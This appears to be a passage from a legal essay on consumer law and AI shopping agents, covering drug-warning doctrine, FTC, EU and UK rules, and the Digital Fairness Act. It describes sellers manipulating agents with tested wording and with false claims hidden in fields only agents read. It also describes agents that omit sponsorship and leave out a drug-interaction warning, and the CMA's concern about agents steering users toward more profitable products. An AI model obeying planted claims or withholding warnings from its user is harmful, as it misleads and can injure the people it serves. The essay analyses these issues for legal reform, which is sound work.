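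West Virginia's highest court rejected the doctrine entirely in *State ex rel. Johnson & Johnson v. Karl* (2007), after a woman died on her third day of taking the heartburn drug Propulsid. The court argued that advertising to patients had weakened the original reasons for the doctrine, and that companies that profit from a drug should warn the people who take it. The state legislature restored the doctrine in 2016.

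*Himes v. Somatics* (2024) kept the learned intermediary doctrine but made it easier for patients to win. Michelle Himes said that electroconvulsive therapy had caused permanent memory loss and that the device's maker had not adequately warned doctors. The company argued that she had to prove a stronger warning would have stopped her doctor from recommending the treatment. The California Supreme Court held that a patient can also win by showing that the doctor would have relayed the stronger warning and that a sensible person in the patient's position would then have refused the treatment.

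### When promotion cancels a warning

A company can warn a doctor in print and then send representatives who play down the warning. In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis* (1973), a patient died after taking Chloromycetin, an antibiotic that can stop the body from making blood cells. The California Supreme Court held that a jury could find the company liable even though the doctor knew of the danger, because heavy promotion may have persuaded the doctor to disregard the warning.

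This argument fits the research on detailing, which suggests that promotion changes prescribing even when doctors already know a drug well. But a patient has to show that promotion affected their own doctor, and courts often rely on that doctor's testimony. In *Motus v. Pfizer* (2001), a widow's claim failed partly because the doctor who prescribed her husband the antidepressant Zoloft had not relied on the company's statements. Many doctors sincerely deny influences that show up in their prescriptions, so courts that rely on their testimony will miss some cases where promotion did affect the prescription.

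Dropping the requirement would cause the opposite error. Companies would then pay for injuries from prescriptions that doctors would have written without any promotion.

### How US law polices drug promotion

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has regulated prescription drug advertising since 1962. An advertisement breaks FDA rules if it is false, omits important facts, or lacks a fair balance between benefits and risks. The printed material that representatives give doctors must not be misleading either. Companies send the FDA their promotional material when they first use it, and usually don't need approval beforehand. When the agency objects, it normally writes to the company to demand a correction.

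Sales conversations are harder to police because there is no text to send to the FDA. Since 2010, the FDA has encouraged doctors to report misleading sales talks. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges in serious cases. In 2007, Purdue's affiliate pleaded guilty to misbranding OxyContin after its staff told doctors the drug was less addictive than other opioids. The company and three executives paid more than $600 million.

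The First Amendment limits these rules. In *United States v. Caronia* (2012), a federal appeals court overturned the conviction of a sales representative who had promoted a drug for unapproved uses, because prosecutors had treated his speech as the crime. Patients can't sue under the FDA's rules, so they rely on state laws about the duty to warn.

The fair balance rule has no general equivalent for ordinary goods. A seller of headphones doesn't have to mention that they hurt after an hour, unless leaving this out makes something else the seller says misleading.

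### Whom a claim has to mislead

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that could affect their choice. If a seller targets a particular group, the FTC judges the claim from that group's point of view. The statement's example is a prescription drug advertisement aimed at doctors, which the FTC would judge by what doctors know.

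The FTC's example is the closest thing in consumer law to a rule for AI agents, because the doctor in it chooses a drug that someone else will take. But a seller could exploit the example's assumption that an expert audience is harder to mislead, since a language model has more information about headphones than most shoppers do. Yet an unsupported phrase about audio experts was enough to make GPT-4o overpay. The FTC might excuse the seller if it judged the claim by how much information the model has. It would do better to judge the claim by how such models behave, which it can test.

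EU and British law both judge whether a claim is misleading by its effect on an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. If a seller targets a group of consumers, the law uses an average member of that group. To be unlawful, the claim must also be likely to cause a "transactional decision", such as a purchase, that the consumer would not otherwise have made. The EU's Court of Justice accepted in 2024 that biases can impair an average consumer's decisions. This makes the test more realistic about people, but a language model is not a consumer.

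A court could avoid this problem by asking how the claim would affect an average consumer who shops through an agent. The principal would still be a person, and the agent's weaknesses would count as part of that person's circumstances.

### A true sentence chosen for one model

Suppose audio experts recommend a pair of headphones. The seller tests nine true sentences on the model behind a popular agent, finds that "Recommended by audio experts" raises sales most, and adds that sentence to the listing. The agent then buys these headphones for $150 when an equally good pair costs $130.

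The FTC would struggle to call this deception, because the sentence is true and leaves no false impression. It could instead argue that the practice is unfair, which doesn't require a false claim, but it would have to show substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. Small losses to many people can count as substantial harm, and users can hardly avoid an influence they can't see. But the sentence contains useful information, and ordinary advertisers test their wording on people all the time.

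EU and British law also prohibit some practices that involve no false statement, such as those that fall short of professional diligence and distort what the average consumer buys. Evidence that the seller chose the sentence because it made the agent ignore price would help a case against the seller, but the seller would probably still win. Drug companies can legally choose the true facts most likely to persuade each doctor, provided they also give a fair account of the risks.

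The case against the seller would be stronger if the sentence were useless to a human reader, like the one about a printed serial number that made GPT-4o favor a product. A seller who added dozens of such details only because they influenced the model's choices would have trouble explaining how they informed anyone.

### A false claim that only the agent reads

Suppose 900 people have bought the headphones, and the seller writes "chosen by over 100,000 customers" in a data field that the shop's website doesn't display. If the agent repeats the claim to its user, this is ordinary deception through an intermediary. US courts have long held people liable for lies they expected someone else to pass on.

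If the agent silently buys the headphones, no person ever believes the false number. The FTC could still argue that the seller misled the user about which product best fitted the request. The unfairness argument is also much stronger than for the true sentence, because a false sales figure benefits only the seller.

The claim is plainly false, so the difficulty under EU and British law is whether the agent's purchase counts as the user's decision. Both also list practices that are always unfair, without requiring proof of an effect on an average consumer. One of these is falsely claiming that an organization has endorsed a product. A false claim that Wirecutter had picked the headphones would probably fall under this ban, even in a hidden field. The lists less clearly cover an invented number of customers.

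English courts had doubted that anyone could deceive a machine, which made it hard to prosecute people who lied to automated systems. The Fraud Act 2006 solved this by treating a false statement as made when someone submits it to a system designed to receive or respond to it, even if no human is involved. In *Renault v. Fleetpro* (2007), a civil case about car discounts, a High Court judge saw no objection in principle to treating a lie told to a claimant's machine as a lie told to the claimant. A court could apply the same reasoning to a shopper's agent, though unlike Renault, the shopper usually doesn't own or program the software.

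Courts will therefore probably find some way to hold the seller liable for the false number. Proving what the seller wrote may be harder than making the legal argument. The seller may show an investigator different text from what it showed the agent, so the case could depend on whether the agent's provider recorded what the agent read.

### Scholars and courts

Christoph Busch, a law professor at the University of Osnabrück, has made the best-known argument for changing EU consumer law. In a 2025 paper, he warned that the EU's planned reform paid little attention to agents that buy for people (MLex, *Regulate autonomous AI agents under EU Digital Fairness Act, research paper says*, 2025). Tamim (2025) writes in *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI* that Busch wanted existing consumer law to work when machines carry out transactions, a more modest aim than writing a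 separate code for AI.

Lawyers who advise businesses see the same gap. In *Custobots and consumer law*, Malloch and Rust (2026) ask whether the average consumer and transactional decision tests will still be suitable, since both are based on human behavior. BEUC, which represents European consumer groups, wants lawmakers to update the definition of the average consumer for a different reason. It argues in *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) that the central concepts of EU consumer law are outdated for the problems people now face online.

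Courts have begun to decide who is responsible for an agent's actions, but not who is responsible for misleading one. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada, the seller, compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds. In August 2026, a US appeals court lifted an order that Amazon had won against Perplexity's Comet shopping agent. The court held, on the evidence so far, that the person accessing Amazon's systems was the user who directed the agent, as Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains. The ruling concerns a computer crime statute, but it would still help a user argue that a lie told to the agent was told to the user, and it would equally help a seller argue that a warning given to the agent was given to the user.

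### The CMA's paper and guidance

In March 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's consumer and competition regulator, published guidance on AI agents and a paper, *Agentic AI and consumers*. The paper warns that an agent may not be a "faithful servant" and may steer people toward more profitable products that suit them less. The CMA holds that consumer law is concerned with the effect on people's decisions, however new the technology. An agent that steers, pressures or misleads people in ways that harm their economic interests is therefore likely to break the law.

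The CMA's guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says a business is as responsible for an AI agent as for an employee, even if another company built the agent. The CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. In one of the guidance's examples, a business offers an agent that finds the cheapest deals. The business should disclose how much of the market the agent searched, how it ranks the results and any links with suppliers. An AI provider that took a 5% commission from some shops would have to disclose those links.

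Neither document deals with a seller who misleads an agent working for the consumer. The CMA's emphasis on effects suggests it could act against such a seller, because the consumer ends up with the wrong headphones whether a person or a model read the false claim. It has not yet said it would, and the paper opposes sweeping new regulation of AI.

### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on November 11, 2026. It would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states. The explanatory text of the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) says the regulation would keep the substance of the old rules on misleading and aggressive practices. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover in some cross-border cases, according to EU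 Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

The proposal does cover AI agents. According to Legal 500, Article 26 applies to any business that offers consumers software that can make contracts for them, including a shop with its own assistant. On first use, the consumer must choose whether to confirm every purchase, some purchases (such as those above a set price), or none, and can change this setting at any time.

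An agent whose provider receives a payment for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest involving the merchant, must disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, even if the consumer has opted out of all confirmations. A provider funded by subscriptions could therefore offer a fully automatic agent, while one funded by commissions would have to interrupt its users. This requirement goes further than the draft AI AGENT Act in the US Senate, which has no rule on fees from sellers.

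The interruption may protect users better than a "Sponsored" label, because the purchase can't go ahead until they respond. But users may learn to click "yes" without reading, as many people do with cookie notices. It is also unclear whether a flat fee for processing every order counts as a payment for proposing a contract. If it does, an agent like Muse might have to ask before almost every purchase.

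Article 10 might cover a seller who writes a misleading listing, though Article 26 does not. Article 10 would prohibit businesses from designing or running online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise distort what they buy. A page written to exploit a model could break this rule if the actions of a consumer's agent count as the consumer's behavior, which the Commission or a court would have to decide.

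The draft Digital Fairness Act's list of banned designs is based on experience with people. It includes creating an impression of scarcity, as Dolejš reports in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*. That tactic mostly fails on AI agents. The Commission could add designs to the list without a new law, so it could use tests on agents to update it.

Busch welcomed the proposal in *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of expert comments, saying that it closes gaps in the EU's existing laws on AI and online platforms, including one on buying agents. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal can protect consumers well where AI agents are involved. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text, which would apply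 12 months after it enters into force.

### When the agent drops a warning

Suppose a user who takes warfarin asks an agent to order something herbal for low mood. The agent reads a listing for St. John's wort, which can make warfarin less effective. The listing says not to take it with blood thinners, but the agent orders it without mentioning the warning.

The seller might argue that it warned the user by warning the AI agent. When a human agent has authority to receive a message, telling the agent usually counts as telling the principal. US law treats electronic messages similarly. Under a model law that nearly every state has adopted, software can make a contract without a person reviewing it, and a message can count as received even if nobody knows it has arrived. A user could therefore be bound by a return policy that only the AI agent read.

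A safety warning is different because it works only if it changes what someone does. US courts ask whether a supplier could reasonably rely on an intermediary to pass the warning on. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), an asbestos case, the California Supreme Court required a supplier to show that it had actually and reasonably relied on its customer to warn others. A seller of St. John's wort would need some reason to believe that shopping agents pass on warnings. The available evidence isn't reassuring, because models that recommended a flight often didn't mention that it was sponsored and sometimes left out its price. Nobody appears to have measured how often shopping agents leave out a safety warning.

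Courts probably shouldn't treat the agent as a learned intermediary. It may have more information about drug interactions than a busy doctor, but it may not have a record of what else its user takes. The doctrine also releases the drug company only because a licensed doctor takes over the duty to advise, and the patient can sue a doctor who advises badly. If an AI provider successfully disclaimed that duty in its terms, extending the doctrine to its agent would leave the injured user with nobody to sue.

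The seller can avoid most of this risk by printing the warning on the bottle, where the user will see it whatever the agent did. If the seller put the warning only in the listing, a court could reasonably hold the seller responsible for the injury. The provider might share the blame if it designed the agent carelessly. Under a new EU directive, makers of defective software can be liable for injuries without proof of carelessness, but only for products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. The directive doesn't cover the price of a bad purchase, but EU consumers can usually return online purchases within 14 days, and the Digital Fairness Act's recitals say that using an agent doesn't waive consumer rights.

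The proposal also requires the provider to share the job of passing on information. If the user has chosen to confirm purchases, the agent must present the main facts about the contract before the user confirms. A user who has given the agent full autonomy may see no information until the parcel arrives.

The seller should bear more of the loss if its own wording caused the agent to drop the warning. A seller could test product descriptions until it found one that led the agent to omit the warning from its summary, even though the warning was still on the page. This would resemble the promotion in *Stevens* but would be easier to prove, because an investigator could rerun the agent without that wording and count how often it passed the warning on.
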